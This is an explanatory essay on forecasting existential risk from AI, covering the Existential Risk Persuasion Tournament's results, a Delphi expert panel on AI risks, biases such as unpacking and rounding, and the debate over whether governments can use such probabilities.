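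In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried to predict events and to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

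| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four misses look more like one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate mistakes, because one general advance in language models could produce all four outcomes. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this exaggerates how badly they did because it treats the outcomes as independent. For a forecaster who expected the outcomes to arrive together, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%.

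The participants overestimated carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Forecasts of AI progress have also been too high, since measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. But the institute reported in 2026 that experts had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

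Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule would predict a sudden break from the trend, so their success here doesn't make them useful for anticipating a sudden capability gain.

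A mistake about the pace of AI distorts a weight even if the forecaster is right about everything else. Suppose she gives a development a 10% chance when the right figure is 40%, and correctly judges that the catastrophe is 10% likely with the development and 1% likely without it. Her overall estimate is 1.9% when it should be 4.6%, and her relative risk is 5.3 when it should be 2.2. She underestimates the danger and overestimates how much the development would increase it.

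In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, found that people who were better at these predictions gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Among the experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, although the best fifth consisted of only five people.

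A high reciprocal score might reflect good judgement or familiarity with the group being predicted. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

### Why exercises produce such different sizes

After the tournament, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster said 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption. The median expert said 6%, compared with 2%. These answers suggest relative risks of about 4.4 and 3, but the original question counted any AI-caused fall in the population to below 5,000, while the later one asked about "human extinction" with no further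 details.

The experts' answer also depended on how the question described AI. The first version described AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly. When the question instead described "transformative AI", meaning that world economic output in one year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, the median expert said 3%. That halves the relative risk to 1.5, although the two descriptions sound like versions of the same development.

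Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obtained far higher probabilities by asking about less extreme outcomes. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and reasons, see what the others said, and can then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be over the five years to September 2030.

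The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as before. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Assuming instead that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five risks remained above 10% and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The tournament's forecasters considered much worse outcomes over a similar period:

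| Outcome by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe as Saeri and colleagues define it (mean) | 21.5% | Not asked |
| AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years (median) | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI reduces the world's population to below 5,000 (median) | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

The experts' highest figure is about a thousand times their lowest, but one person could consistently hold all three views, so the gap doesn't show that experts' worry grew that much between 2022 and 2025. The panels also contained different people, and a few very worried respondents can raise a mean a lot (one was enough in *Conditional Trees*) while barely changing a median. Some members of the Delphi panel nominated themselves, and all members rated their own specialities. Both may have pushed the estimates up. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures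 as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

The comparison between the two policy scenarios comes closer to a causal weight than most conditional forecasts do, because it concerns what would happen if people acted differently. Mitigation lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics, the race between developers, from about 17% to 7%, and the estimate for dangerous capabilities to 12%. But the experts were given only a brief description of the mitigations, so they may have imagined different policies. Risks with higher initial estimates also had more room to fall.

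The choice between a mean and a median can matter just as much within a single analysis. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 81%. Each step averages 41%, so the average risk is about 17%, but the risk is below 1% in three of the four combinations. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses this kind of reasoning to argue that averages mislead, and concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be below 3%. That may describe the most likely situation, but a government comparing expected losses would still need the average.

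### Distortions in the estimates

Listing more pathways to an outcome tends to raise people's estimate of its total probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and is then asked about ten separate routes to it. If 1% seems like the smallest answer worth giving, she may give each route 1% and end up with a total of nearly 10%. Psychologists call this unpacking bias. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) quotes a warning from Sandberg and Bostrom that the bias probably affected their 2008 survey of catastrophic risks. Breaking one pathway into more steps can instead lower the estimate, and critics of Carlsmith's chain raise this objection to it.

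The tournament shows no obvious sign of unpacking bias. Superforecasters' median probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 from biological threats, AI, nuclear weapons and natural events add up to about 8%. Their median for a catastrophe from any cause, which they estimated separately, was 9.05%. If listing the dangers had greatly inflated the individual estimates, their sum would probably exceed the overall median. This check is rough, because medians don't have to add up, the biological figures come from a later survey, and the 9.05% includes causes that aren't on the list.

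Relative risk is especially sensitive to rounding when the probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster believes that a loss of monitoring would raise the risk from 0.06% to 0.14%, a relative risk of 2.3. If she rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, both figures become 0.1% and the relative risk becomes 1. The same rounding would hardly matter if the risk rose from 6% to 14%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why an ordinary track record doesn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters whose questions are spread evenly over all probabilities. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their answers differ on only one question in 100, where their scores barely differ. Identifying the better forecaster with 95%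 confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score, which measures squared error.

A test that consisted only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, her estimates are very likely too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be less than 1%. But even someone who passed this test would only have shown skill at judging those 500 events, which might have nothing in common with an AI catastrophe.

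Correlated developments lead people to count the same danger twice. In the Delphi study, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Anyone who treated the 18 leading risks as independent 10% chances would calculate an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the largest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Warning signs overlap in the same way, so an analyst can't simply multiply their relative risks.

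### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. A forecaster can support a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Estimates of asteroid risk use both, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar events nor a reliable theory, so they must rely on personal judgement. In the tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of the probability of extinction among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

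Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it. Their objection is also partly political, since a government that restricts open-weight models burdens people and companies and owes them a better reason than a number nobody can explain. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, where a forecaster's track record is informative. In effect, they accept forecasts of whether a development will happen, but not of how much it would change the risk of extinction.

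A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. This is also a claim about what would change the probability of an outcome that has never happened, so if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a defensible view about who should justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

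In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who then worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities for long-term and unprecedented events are useful in general and potentially useful for policy. One reason to agree is that a government's decisions imply a weight, much as a developer's decision to halt can. Suppose a measure costs $50 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.5%, so a government that refuses it because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower.

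The example also shows when disagreement about the probability matters. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median expert put it at 12%. Both figures would justify the $50 billion measure. If the measure cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and only the experts' figure would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, but they also want those policies to be beneficial if the risk is negligible, which the $50 billion measure might not be.

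The calculation assumes that somebody knows the measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an overall probability of doom doesn't show how much a measure would reduce it. It is also unclear what the world would look like without any mitigation, because companies already try to make AI controllable in order to sell it. If the weight of an intermediate development is causal, it is therefore more useful to a government than the total risk, but it is also harder to check.

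In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. His example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Somebody extrapolating from the visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. However, the evidence shows only that the probability is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all three hidden sides have stars. The single figure of 1/3 conceals this range, which comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides.

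Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, whose estimates initially differed by a factor of 250. Both groups could give the evidence for catastrophe a weight of 0.05%. The sceptics might give the evidence against it 49.95% and put the remaining 50% down to ignorance, while the concerned group might give the evidence against it 0.15% and put 99.8% down to ignorance. Dividing the weight of the evidence for catastrophe by the combined weight of the evidence for and against it gives 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. Nobody asked the participants for these weights, so this is only a possible explanation of their disagreement. Lohn also concedes that people may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

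### Rankings and what each method can support

Rowe and Beard distinguish between using probabilities to predict catastrophes, to set priorities, and to help different groups coordinate. Prediction requires accurate numbers, but setting priorities may require only ranking the risks correctly. If forecasters exaggerate every risk by the same factor, the ranking will still be correct.

The tournament offers some support for relying on the order in which analyses rank the risks. Experts thought extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Ord and the superforecasters also both rank AI above nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons above natural events, as a risk of extinction or existential catastrophe. But Ord puts the risk from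 AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters put it at only about five times.

Even the order of the risks can depend on the outcome being considered. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons (4%) ahead of AI (2.13%). In the Delphi study, the five most severe risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Rankings seem reliable enough to separate a few leading risks from minor ones, but not to order risks that are ranked close together.

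In 2013, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no estimate of the risk of human extinction had used a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, later concluded that no single method is best. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared the methods behind them by rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. The earlier working paper by Rowe and Beard explains what several of these methods can and can't do:

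| Method | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past data | Rates of smaller events and near misses, as inputs to a larger estimate | No past human extinction to count, and conditions may have changed |
| Fault trees | Finding the largest contributing cause, or the cheapest one to reduce | Analysts may miss causes, and the probabilities must come from elsewhere |
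| Bayesian networks | Updating the probability of each event as others occur | The origin of the precise inputs is not always clear |
| One expert's estimate | A clear figure for public discussion, or a placeholder | Personal bias, or a figure chosen for its effect |
| An average of many experts | A first step where there is little information | Biases that the experts share don't cancel out |
| Experts weighted by their accuracy on test questions | Better estimates than a simple average, where test questions exist | No clear way to test accuracy on distant catastrophes |

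Past data can reassure people too much. An event with a 0.4% chance each year has a 67% chance of not happening in a century, so a century without the event is weak evidence that it can't happen. Analysts can partly correct for this by counting near misses, but then they have to decide how close an incident must come to count as one. That decision would be difficult for AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

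Single estimates also need care because they may have been chosen for their effect on readers. According to Rowe and Beard, Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war because he expected more people to take a lower number seriously. His figure might have served that purpose, but an analyst who copied it into a causal model would get an answer that was too low. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, warns that better analyses will require large investments and argues that analysts should design their work to support decisions. To weight an intermediate development this way, an analyst would first decide whether the decision-maker needs a warning sign to watch or a cause to prevent.
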